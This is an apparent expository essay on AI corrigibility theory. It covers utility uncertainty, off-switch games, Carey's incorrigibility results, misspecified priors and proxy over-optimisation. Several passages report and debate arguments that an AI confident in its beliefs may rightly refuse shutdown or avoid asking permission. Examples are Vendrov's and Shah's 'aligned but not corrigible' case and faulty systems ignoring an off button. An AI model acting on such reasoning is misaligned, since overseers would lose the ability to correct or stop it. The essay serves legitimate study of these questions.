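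Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring, even if it is still uncertain, when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining uncertainty, or when getting that evidence would lose more value than it would add. For example, suppose a machine is 90 per cent sure that people want A and 10 per cent sure that they want B. Acting on A now has an expected value of 90, and acting after learning the truth would have a value of 100. If learning the truth would reduce that value by 11, to 89, the machine acts on A at once, despite a 10 per cent chance of achieving nothing that people want.

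*Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the same point, arguing that people who rely on uncertainty for safety should look instead at how much the machine expects to learn. For example, the garden robot, which thought its owner 60 per cent likely to prefer a tidy garden, has about 0.97 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. It expects to gain about 0.19 bits from seeing whether the owner pulls weeds. If both types of owner were equally likely to pull weeds, the robot would be just as uncertain but would expect to learn nothing by watching, so it would have no reason to watch before deciding what to do.

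If the robot's model is right, it can learn no more than 0.97 bits on average from everything it ever observes, so the expected gain from each new observation must also eventually become tiny. But bits don't measure importance. A one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying something irreplaceable adds very little to the robot's uncertainty but could still be well worth checking.

Rohin Shah has argued that a powerful machine would do a great deal of checking. A machine with a billion years ahead of it should spend a thousand of them on a single question if the answer has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling what it achieves. That makes careless early action less likely than in the example where finding out cost 11. But it helps only if the machine can recognise that the question is open and find relevant evidence.

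### Is watching harmless?

Russell next replied that staying on to learn ("do nothing, keep observing") is also an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. If there is any chance that people would object, for instance because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, it should propose to keep observing and let them refuse. He saw no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless.

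This is a fair point about the game, but it relies on the game's assumptions about people. If people sometimes refuse by mistake, a machine confident that its watching helps them does better by not asking, like Rob with the hotel. People may also have trouble judging the proposal, because the main purpose of the watching is to prepare the machine for what it does afterwards. The watching itself could do no damage and still make the machine more ready to act on a mistaken conclusion.

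Russell also asked how much a small error would matter. Suppose the prior rules out people's true utility function but allows one that is 0.1 per cent different, meaning that a machine maximising it would give people at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had. He thought people would probably still be much better off than they would be without the machine. In the scores used earlier, they would get at least 99.9 with the machine instead of 60 by themselves.

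Alexander had used the same figure of 0.1 per cent to make a different point, that a machine with a slightly wrong goal would still refuse to shut down. Both points can be right, since such a machine could be impossible to correct and also very good for people. The figure applies only if the error is small when measured in utility, and an error that looks small in a program or a list of preferences might be large in utility. Yudkowsky expects that for any learning rule anyone now knows how to state, the machine's final average over the possible goals would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. In the exchange he states this as MIRI's concern and does not derive it, so a large part of his case depends on a judgement about rules that nobody has yet written.

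Russell and Yudkowsky came closer to agreement on whether learning preferences is easier than writing them down. Alexander had described value learning as moving the problem up a level, since designers must still specify how the machine learns. Russell replied that this is real progress, just as someone asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number makes real progress by writing down a correct algorithm instead of guessing the answer. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he argued that if the designers left out a line of the rule, the resulting machine would not let them put it back.

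### When the machine might be right to refuse

Ivan Vendrov defends utility uncertainty by separating two ways the machine could go wrong. In Yudkowsky's original example, people's true utility function isn't among the machine's hypotheses. Vendrov agrees that this would be serious, but calls it an error in the prior, the kind that Ryan Carey's games examine. He therefore supposes that the true function is one of the three hypotheses, and asks whether the machine is right to believe that a shutdown would be bad for people.

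If the machine is right, its refusal to shut down serves people better than their own choice would. In the table, people who managed to shut it down would get 60 instead of 95. If it is wrong, then it is a very capable machine with false beliefs. One possible cause is a bug in its code, but Vendrov thinks a bug would threaten almost any approach to alignment. He worries more about competition, because developers may select machines more for their ability to get things done than for the accuracy of their beliefs, and careful reasoning about uncertainty may take too many resources. That would be a serious weakness in the proposal, but it has little to do with updated deference.

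Shah reached a similar view in a comment on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*. He wrote that if the other obstacles to utility uncertainty were overcome, a machine that maximised expected utility under its learned distribution would seem fine, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. It would be "aligned but not corrigible". Elsewhere he has compared it to a good parent who doesn't act on a furious toddler's wish that the parent were dead, which leaves the child better off.

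Vendrov's argument answers the claim that refusing shutdown must be a failure. It is much less reassuring to the people overseeing the machine, who would see it refuse whether its beliefs were true or false and would have no independent way to tell which. Vendrov doesn't present the argument as a full case for utility uncertainty, and he grants that this approach may simply move all the difficulty of alignment into other parts of the design, which could turn a hard problem into an impossible one.

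Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that many people want corrigibility precisely because they doubt that anyone can solve that problem. They had hoped that a correctable machine would let them manage without a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Christiano takes fully updated deference to show that uncertainty can't make this possible, because it no longer keeps a machine correctable once the machine has taken in all the evidence. On this view, assuming that the truth is among the machine's hypotheses takes for granted a solution to the problem that made people want an off switch.

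Even so, Christiano thinks a machine with realistic uncertainty about human wishes is very unlikely to murder everyone, because people so obviously don't want to be murdered. He also reports a more modest version of Russell's hopes, from a discussion between them. Inferring what people want may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science might improve quickly enough that the best current prior is always good enough for the machines of the day. Christiano finds this mostly plausible as a brief stopgap, or if AI automates much of cognitive science research.

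Another response to Vendrov was that designers could let a good prior learn from data, then inspect the preferences it had learned, before putting it into a superintelligent agent. That would reduce the harm from early mistakes, but people would still have to recognise a bad result.

### Permanent deference

Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) distinguishes correctable behaviour from a lasting property of a machine. Gillen describes Yudkowsky's original idea as a machine that somehow understands that it may be flawed and keeps that understanding as it learns. He thinks this is possible in principle, since it is easy to construct a toy prior that never updates certain abstract beliefs. Building it into a realistic general reasoner would be much harder, because the machine would routinely have to become confident about other things.

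A commenter asked why a machine that updates on people's complaints doesn't already count as corrigible. Gillen replied that the machine's behaviour is corrigible, but the mechanism that produces it isn't, because that mechanism stops working after some number of updates. The commenter said this was untrue, because enough evidence can always reverse a Bayesian's belief unless the Bayesian has completely ruled out the alternative. The commenter's example was that even people with a lifetime of evidence that the sun rises in the east would change their minds if it failed to do so.

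The commenter appealed to the martingale property, which says that if a Bayesian's model is right, its expected future probability for a hypothesis equals its present one. He was wrong to conclude that the next update is as likely to be downward as upward, because the property only requires the changes to average zero. A machine that is 99 per cent confident might expect a 99 per cent chance of rising to certainty and a 1 per cent chance of falling to zero. The machine may therefore come to expect corrections very rarely, even though it would still respond to one.

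The argument about strong evidence is better. Thirty bits of evidence shift the odds by a factor of about a billion, so they would bring a billion-to-one belief to roughly even odds. The commenter adds that a sensible reasoner would look for a new hypothesis at that point rather than conclude that a one-in-a-billion coincidence had happened. If people were plainly terrified of what the machine was doing, it would suspect that it had missed something about their values. This kind of deference could last indefinitely, as long as people had good reasons for their corrections.

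The commenter thinks that demanding more than this is asking for the impossible. A rational machine would have to let people change their minds, and its mind, forever, without ever concluding that they were confused or untruthful. He suggests calling that "unreasonably-unlimited corrigibility" and doesn't think anyone needs it.

He is right that Bayesian uncertainty can't supply it, but Gillen and Yudkowsky agree with him. A machine might still have it if designers made it accept shutdown for some reason other than its estimate of people's preferences. Being open to new evidence may also not be enough. A machine that received thirty bits of evidence from people's protests might revise its beliefs only after doing something irreversible, or revise them promptly and still not hand over control.

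Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly may lack a fact about the world that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. This gives the robot another reason to listen to her warnings, and sometimes to stop. The reason weakens as the robot comes to know more than she does about both the world and her preferences.

### What the two sides disagree about

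Alexander did not take a side between Russell and Yudkowsky, but thought they mainly disagreed about whether a machine could end up with a model of human preferences that was wrong and could not be corrected. Russell's replies make sense if this can't happen, and Yudkowsky's if it can. One of Russell's doctoral students reported an informal survey at his centre in which two-thirds of respondents sided more with Yudkowsky. The student, who was among them, objected that an assistance game fails when its designers get the prior or the updating rule wrong, which is exactly when they would want the machine to let them shut it down.

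Neither side expects deference to last regardless of what the machine learns. Russell regards deference as protection while the machine is learning, and expects a broad prior and plenty of evidence to bring it close enough to people's real preferences that they no longer need that protection. Yudkowsky wants deference to protect against a mistake in the learning process itself, so he needs it to last after the machine has stopped learning. They disagree about how far from people's true preferences a machine would be when it decided it had learned enough, given a prior and a learning rule that someone could actually write.

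## What if the true preferences are missing from its hypotheses?

Bayes' rule updates a prior probability by multiplying it, so strong evidence can overturn a billion-to-one belief but can't raise a probability of zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to keep a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Otherwise even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese couldn't change their minds. Likewise, a machine that learns preferences can't learn people's true ones if its designers left them out of its prior.

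### The closest wrong answer

Such a machine usually doesn't stay confused. It becomes confident in something false. Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, state the standard result for a finite list of hypotheses. As independent observations accumulate, the probability of one hypothesis approaches 1 and the rest approach 0, even if none of them is true. The winner is the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, which measures how much worse it predicts the data than the truth would. (Every hypothesis must start with some probability, and one must be strictly closest.)

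Suppose the garden robot's list contains only owners who like a tidy garden, who pull weeds on 80 per cent of days, and owners who like a wild one, who do so on 30 per cent. The real owner likes clear paths and a long meadow, and pulls weeds from the path on 60 per cent of days. The divergences are

tidy: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

wild: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) ≈ 0.192

The "tidy" hypothesis is closer. After 100 typical days, the odds in its favour have risen from 1.5:1 to about 9,400:1, and the robot mows the meadow with almost no doubt.

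Neither hypothesis fits the evidence well. A tidy owner should have pulled weeds on about 80 of those days, and 60 is five standard deviations short. A statistician would suspect that the model was wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. The theorem also measures closeness by how well a hypothesis predicts behaviour, not by how much utility is lost through an error. It therefore doesn't guarantee that the error will be as small as the 0.1 per cent of utility that Russell imagined.

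In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result for much richer models, which can contain infinitely many hypotheses and still leave out the true one. The posterior then concentrates near the hypotheses closest to the truth among those the prior allows.

### Carey's games

Misspecification can also remove the system's reason to obey. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a series of small games in which a person recommends actions and a system decides whether to follow them. The reward depends on a number θ, known only to the person, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe route gives a reward of 1. A risky route gives 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A working system infers θ from the person's recommendation and takes the better route.

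There is a 10 per cent chance that the system contains a sign error and values the risky route at 2 + 52θ. That comes to 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. The faulty system is still uncertain about θ and still learns about it from her, but nothing it could learn would change its choice. It always takes the risky route. With probability 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so she loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to her average result, and since no outcome pays more than 2, she can't make up the loss. The best she can average is

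0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Carey then adds a button on the risky route that shuts the system down for a payoff of 0. If the system can choose whether to obey the button, a faulty system ignores it, because it expects at least 2 from carrying on. If the designers hard-code obedience, the human can recommend the safe route every time and press the button whenever the system takes the risky one. A working system then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

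The hard-coded button works only if the system has to pass it. Carey tries several patches for a system that can go round it.

| Change to the game | What the faulty system does | Can the person average more than 0? |
|---|---|---|
| A path round the button | Takes the path, since she might press the button | No |
| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working system | No, she gets 0 |
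| A reward equal to what it expects from carrying on, with a small penalty for avoiding the button | Accepts shutdown | Yes |
| The same reward, with a small gain from avoiding the button | Avoids the button | No |

Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, gives the system exactly the reward for shutdown that it would otherwise have expected. Even a small gain from avoiding the button could defeat this, and the system would have one if it could find another use for the button's parts or computing power. Designers could instead adjust the reward so that the system is always exactly indifferent between being shut down and avoiding shutdown, but then its preferences wouldn't determine what it does. If the person broke every tie, the system would defer whenever shutdown was possible and lose the independence that made it useful.

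Carey also finds a gap in the trial period that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys every order while checking how well its model predicts them. Suppose a programming error merges a good action and a bad one into a single category. The person always orders the good one, but the robot records only the category, so its predictions look perfect. When the trial ends, the robot chooses the same category and carries out the bad action every time, which means that if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down again.

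Carey chose −50 as the worst outcome. If it were −20, the person would come out ahead on average even with a faulty system ignoring her, but she would still have no influence over that system. This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, because the theorem assumes a correct posterior and the faulty system's is wrong.

One co-author replies in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that, as far as they know, the inventors of CIRL never believed it solved the problem Carey posed. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't fix the faulty system. The essay also shows that some failures are mild. In a game of 100 rounds, a robot told to shut down may stay on to propose something else, and giving the person a third answer, "wait", restores its obedience to shutdown. Carey's faulty system does exactly what the person tried to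 stop, whereas the disobedient robots in the essay mostly pause or act cautiously and are unlikely to do what the person has just refused. But those robots still have the person's true preferences among their hypotheses.

The same author describes an assistant that is sure its owner loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, it may conclude that she has a bias against admitting to plain tastes. It can explain away anything she says if its model of human error is flexible enough.

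### Preferences and mistakes

Suppose Ben usually loses at chess to his daughter. He may be a weak player who wants to win, or a strong player who wants her to win. Watching him play strangers might show which is true, but only to someone who already assumes something about how Ben chooses moves based on what he wants.

Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the assumption is unavoidable. They imagine a machine that knows what a person would do in every situation and must split this behaviour into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). Any reward function fits, because some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. The following explanations all predict every move Ben will ever make.

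| What Ben wants | How Ben plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Imperfectly, with ordinary human biases |
| Nothing | He makes these moves whatever he wants |
| To make exactly the moves he makes | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the moves he makes | As badly as possible |
| To lose | By aiming for the opposite of what he wants, with the same biases |

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Given a program for Ben's behaviour, the explanations in the three middle rows take only a few more lines of code. The explanation in the top row also has to specify Ben's biases, and human biases are intricate. In one experiment, people's offers for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for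 chocolate than for wine. The explanation in the bottom row is the one in the top row with two minus signs added.

A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish what Ben wants from its exact opposite, and it probably ranks the empty explanations above both. The argument that the true explanation is complex is informal, though, and all measures of simplicity depend somewhat on the programming language. A machine could end up with Carey's sign error even if no programmer made a mistake. Whatever the machine did, the result would be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

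This failure differs from a missing hypothesis because it can happen even when the true preferences are among the machine's hypotheses. Imagine a machine that gives Ben's true preferences and their opposite equal probability. Evidence doesn't change those probabilities, and every action has an average utility of zero. If Ben shouts "stop", he means "stop" under one hypothesis and "carry on" under the other, so the machine has no reason to defer to him even though it is as uncertain as it could be.

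Nobody would deliberately build that machine. Designers would assume that people mostly try to get what they want, and Mindermann and Armstrong agree that some such "normative assumptions" are needed. They hope that a small set may be enough, because people make these assumptions about one another all the time and often reach the same conclusions.

Christiano is less hopeful about how much designers would have to supply. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any series of observations. He considers even this problem wide open. A perfect model of a person only allows a machine to imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine also needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and Christiano calls this error model "the main affair".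 Simple error models work for driving from one place to another, but he doubts they can work for designing a city. Asking what the brain is really optimising doesn't help much either, since the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

### What the remedies cost

Designers could broaden the prior. If the garden robot had considered owners who like both clear paths and long grass, it might have spared the meadow. But a garden with forty features that an owner may like or dislike already allows about a trillion combinations. Designers will have to use shortcuts, as Carey notes, and each shortcut may leave something out. They also can't simply add a hypothesis for "none of these", because the robot would need an estimate of how often an owner with unlisted tastes pulls weeds. Broadening the prior also makes the other problem worse, because a prior that excludes nothing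 about how people plan includes the possibility that Ben wants to lose.

The robot could instead check how well its best hypothesis fits, as the statistician did, and stop if the fit is poor. That would save the meadow but wouldn't help with Ben, since all five explanations fit him perfectly. It could also produce constant alarms, because the usual models of human choice are known to differ detectably from real human data.

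Better models of human error would attack the problem more directly, and researchers disagree about how good they must be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found bad news and good news. For any set of observed choices from a continuous range, they can construct a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as one likes, but whose preferences the machine gets badly wrong. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the machine happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur naturally. Under a smoothness condition they prove instead that

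average squared error in the inferred preferences ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

where c reflects how sharply behaviour singles out one set of preferences. Halving the error in the human model then halves the bound. The condition roughly requires that if raising the value of something has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes that action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues found the hopeful pattern in small grid worlds and a lunar landing game, with both simulated biases and real players. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

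Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before a machine draws faulty conclusions. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they criticise the way Hong and colleagues measure error. If someone values A at 0.01 and B at 0, and a machine learns the reverse, the numerical error is tiny, but the machine makes the wrong choice every time. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all plans identically. By that measure, very mild errors in the human model can produce very large errors in the inferred preferences. This measure is more relevant for a machine that will act on what it has learned, so improving the human model may not make the machine proportionately safer.

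Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose treating people as resource-rational, which might narrow the possible errors. Resource-rational people make sensible use of limited time and attention, for example by relying on habits to save the effort of planning. A machine that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer, and would conclude that Ben is a hurried player who wants to win. That conclusion would usually be right about fathers who lose at chess, but wrong about those who lose on purpose so their daughters can win. The designers would also have supplied a view of human nature that the machine can't check against behaviour alone.

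Russell's fallback is for cognitive science to keep pace with the machines. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to make machines good at predicting people, but predicting people doesn't separate what they want from the mistakes they make. Keeping pace also requires replacing the prior in existing machines, which works only if those machines accept correction.

### Is there a true utility function to find?

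Christiano suspects we will learn from cognitive science that the question of what a person really wants wasn't well defined. Spizzirri (2026) argues for something close to this in *The Specification Trap*. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If people have no utility function, every hypothesis in the prior has the wrong form, however many there are.

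Spizzirri relies mainly on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a country that offers material security without political freedom. A utility function has to rank one above the other or make them equal. If they were equal, adding a month's free rent to either option would be enough to make her choose it. If she would still be torn, her preferences have a gap, and experiments have found such gaps in real people. A machine that fits a utility function to her choices will assign a trade-off between freedom and security that she never accepted.

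Preferences also change. Some changes come from learning, and a machine could allow for these by aiming at what people would want if they were better informed. But people also adapt to what is available, and sometimes set out to change their own tastes, for instance by practising an art until they enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that in these cases neither the old preferences nor the new ones need be better informed than the other. A machine that aims to satisfy whatever people want at the moment might also have an incentive to change what they want, as the social media feed may do.

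With many people, a single utility function can fail to exist even if each person has one. Suppose three neighbours vote on a plot of land:

- Ana prefers a meadow to a playground and a playground to a car park.
- Bo prefers a playground to a car park and a car park to a meadow.
- Cleo prefers a car park to a meadow and a meadow to a playground.

Two of the three neighbours prefer the meadow to the playground, two prefer the playground to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the meadow. No utility function can represent this cycle. Adding up the neighbours' utilities would avoid it, but someone must then decide how much Ana's disappointment counts against Bo's.

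Spizzirri adds that the machine's own activity can change what a value means. People may train an assistant to act only with their consent, and later consent to things they would once have refused, because the assistant has cultivated their trust. The assistant cannot tell from the preferences it learned earlier whether that still counts as consent. Spizzirri considers Russell's design a real improvement on a fixed objective, but objects that the machine still updates towards a target of a fixed kind. The paper's alternative, a machine whose values form through continuing interaction with people, is much less worked out, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build it.

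The defenders' best answer draws on points that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede. They accept that uncertainty over utility functions may prevent some dangerous incentives, and that people willingly trade their values off in narrow settings such as buying groceries. They also report that many decision theorists think rational preferences may have gaps, as long as there is some consistent way to fill them. A machine that maximised any such completed ranking would never choose something the person definitely considers worse than an available alternative. It would impose a preference on her only where she had none. For a group, maximising any weighted sum of utilities that gives everyone some weight avoids outcomes that everybody considers worse than an available alternative. Almost everybody definitely prefers to avoid catastrophe, so a machine could be wrong about freedom and security, or about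 the neighbours' plot, and still avoid the outcomes that worry Russell's critics most.

This defence seems right about gaps and disagreement, although a machine that filled in people's preferences for them would be making decisions that many would rather make themselves. It is weaker on changing preferences, since a machine able to shape what people want can also shape what they object to. The defence also depends on the machine having learned a ranking that respects people's definite preferences. A learner whose hypotheses all have the wrong form settles on the one that best predicts behaviour. That hypothesis may get even a definite preference wrong if the observed behaviour rarely depended on it, as with people's preference for keeping the atmosphere.

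## What does an uncertain machine optimise when nobody corrects it?

Once the garden robot has learned all it can, it might still be only 80 per cent sure that its owner likes a tidy garden. If nobody objects to its plans, any restraint has to come from how it makes decisions.

### One goal made from several

An expected-utility maximiser scores each action a by averaging over its hypotheses:

Ū(a) = p₁U₁(a) + p₂U₂(a) + … + pₙUₙ(a)

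Here U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions people might have, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The probabilities change while the machine is learning and stay constant once it stops, so Ū is then a single fixed utility function. A machine that was certain of Ū would rank all actions in the same order as the uncertain one, so nobody could tell the two apart by their actions.

As an invented illustration, suppose a machine has one unit of resources to split between two goods, x and y. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that people care only about x, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that they care only about y. If utility is linear, meaning that it rises in proportion to the amount of the good, the average is

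0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

This is highest when x is 1, so the machine puts everything into x and accepts a 40 per cent chance of producing nothing that people want. It would do the same if it were 51 per cent sure, or completely sure. It would have a reason to wait only if it expected more evidence.

Now suppose that returns diminish, so that utility is the square root of the amount. The machine maximises 0.6√x + 0.4√y, and the best split is about 0.69 to 0.31. This moderation comes from diminishing returns rather than from uncertainty, because a machine that was certain people valued both goods, with those weights, would choose the same split.

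### When an extreme is the right choice

Putting everything into x looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that such a choice can be correct. In its main example, a robot moves along a row of three squares. One hypothesis rewards it for each turn on the left-hand square, and the other for each turn on the right-hand square. The robot assigns the first hypothesis a probability of 50.1 per cent, so it stays on the left-hand square forever.

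Before anyone knows which hypothesis the robot will find likelier, the extreme policy is the better choice under both, even though it seems unfair to the right-hand one. A person who cares only about the right-hand square would do better with an even chance of having the robot there permanently than with a robot that walks back and forth, because walking wastes turns in the middle.

Armstrong suggests that the example makes people uncomfortable because they know their own values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both. When Armstrong makes the reward for another turn on a square shrink slowly, as 1/(1 + log n) after n turns there, the best policy returns to both squares infinitely often, as long as both hypotheses have nonzero probability.

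Even if the robot visits the right-hand square infinitely often, the wait can be very long. If it gives that square a probability of 1 per cent, another turn on the left remains the better choice until n exceeds about 10⁴². In practice, diminishing returns this mild would not protect an unlikely hypothesis.

The robot's choice also depends on how far the hypotheses conflict. Armstrong adds a square that is worth 0.7 under the left-hand hypothesis and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its average is about 0.6, compared with 0.501 for the left-hand square, so the robot chooses the compromise even though utility is linear. But if the new square is worth 1.5 under one hypothesis and −0.1 under the other, its average is about 0.7, and the robot goes there and harms whoever holds the losing preference.

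Armstrong concludes that people needn't worry too much about over-optimisation if four conditions hold. The machine must average over its hypotheses instead of acting on the most likely one. The true utility function must be among them, without an unfair penalty to its probability. The hypotheses must be on a common scale, and the machine must account for any diminishing returns. Armstrong thinks the condition about the true utility function is the hardest to meet, because learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses and human values are probably complicated.

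Such a penalty would do a lot of damage in the square-root example, because each good's share is proportional to the square of its probability. Cutting the probability of y from 0.4 to 0.04 would cut its share from 31 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent.

### The good that no hypothesis mentions

Suppose people also value a third good, z, which none of the machine's hypotheses includes. Resources start equally divided among the three, and people's true utility is √x + √y + √z. The machine moves everything out of z, because z adds nothing to its score. The score rises 25 per cent, from 0.58 to 0.72, while true utility falls 20 per cent, from 1.73 to 1.39. The machine has over-optimised its proxy even though it hedged between x and y.

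Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective depends on only some of them. People prefer more of every attribute, but a resource constraint means that the machine can't increase them all. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective.

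Their main theorem describes when this is disastrous. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually pushes true utility below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy of the kind they consider if and only if the problem satisfies a compactness condition, which roughly requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

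Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four scores, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The best possible system scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the other two scores can't go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 on each of the first two and 0 on the others, for a total of 14.1. True utility rises at first, because the squares start out adding up to less than 100, and then falls.

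Here, diminishing returns have the opposite effect to the one in Armstrong's example. They make the machine spread its resources among the goods included in its hypotheses, but they also make omitting a good more harmful, because the last remaining units of that good are the most valuable. If people's true utility were x + y + z, moving everything out of z would leave their utility unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a form of diminishing returns as a sufficient condition for compactness.

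Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* illustrates the theorem's limits with two goods. Their combined cost can't exceed a fixed budget, neither quantity can fall below zero, and true utility is the sum of the two quantities. A machine that counts only one good ends up with about 4.25 of it and none of the other. True utility therefore falls from 6 to about 4.25 for people who started with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4, for people who started with 2 of each. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it isn't enough to show that people end up worse off than they started. The condition also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although a machine can over-optimise under those too.

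Neth suggests a condition that fits the worry better: some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and any attainable world in which it falls to that minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off, even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Few people would deny that something like this is true of clean air or personal freedom. Like the original theorem, the result describes where optimisation ends up but not how long it takes to get there.

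Uncertainty does help with omissions, because the averaged objective includes every feature that appears in any hypothesis. A machine with a thousand hypotheses will usually leave out less than a machine with one. But a feature that is included may still get few resources. If the machine assigns a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that only z matters, z gets about 0.02 per cent of the resources under square-root utility and 1 per cent under logarithmic utility. The protection therefore depends heavily on how sharply returns diminish in the machine's model.

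Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a machine can be safe if it keeps every attribute its proxy omits constant, or if a person keeps replacing the proxy before the old one stops working. Neither option helps much when nobody corrects the machine. Replacing the proxy is itself a correction, and the machine would need some way to measure an attribute to hold it constant, in which case the designers might as well have included that attribute in the objective.

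### Small probabilities and enormous stakes

Suppose the original machine also assigns a probability of 0.001 to the hypothesis that people care only about a fourth good, w, with stakes a million times larger than for x and y. In the average, w now has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, compared with about 0.6 for x.

| Machine's hypotheses | Linear utility | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
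| x and y | All to x | 69% to x, 31% to y |
| The same, plus z with probability 0.01 | All to x | 0.02% to z |
| x and y, plus w with probability 0.001 and a million times the stakes | All to w | All to w except about half a millionth |
| The same, with every hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 1 | All to x | About two millionths to w |

The machine spends nearly everything on w, though it is 99.9 per cent sure that w is worthless. Diminishing returns hardly help. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty (how to act when unsure which moral theory is right) call this problem fanaticism. If utility has no upper limit, for any probability above zero, some stake is large enough to outweigh everything the machine is confident about. A very broad prior makes the problem worse, because it includes more unlikely hypotheses that might carry huge stakes.

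The stakes don't even have to be large to begin with. A reader commenting on *When Goodharting is optimal* suggested that if a machine is unsure how quickly returns diminish, the hypotheses on which they diminish slowly will probably dominate the average. An example bears this out. Let x and y have square-root utility as before, and let w have a probability of 0.001 and linear utility, with equal stakes at one unit. With one unit of resources, w gets nothing. It continues to get nothing until the machine has about 130,000 units, and after that it gets every further unit. With a million units, it has 87 per cent of the total. The machine's beliefs are the same throughout. (How a machine might come to have so much more to spend is partly a question about time.)

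Normalisation puts the hypotheses on a common scale. When each one is rescaled to run from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best, w drops from almost everything to almost nothing (bottom row of the table). Armstrong says that normalising removes the problem entirely, though every standard method introduces small distortions.

The size of that change is a little alarming, because it doesn't reflect anything the machine has learned about people. Doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change which choices it recommends. Nothing within a single hypothesis therefore determines whether its stakes are a million times larger than another's, so somebody has to supply an exchange rate between them. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, describes a planner who cares about both the total well-being of a population and its average. A weighting that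 seems reasonable today could let the total swamp the average if technology made a much larger population possible. Eckersley finds similar problems in more elaborate methods, including an imaginary parliament in which moral theories vote.

Scaling by best and worst outcomes also gives strange results when the options change. If someone discovers a way to produce a thousand times more w, and utility is linear in w, the best outcome under that hypothesis becomes a thousand times better. After rescaling, each unit of w counts a thousandth as much as before. If the attainable value has no limit, there is no best outcome to scale by.

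Designers could instead bound each utility function. If all the functions lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 can't change any action's score by more than 0.001. This prevents fanaticism, but a machine already close to the bound would treat saving another million lives as worth almost nothing. It also doesn't help with omissions, since z still gets nothing.

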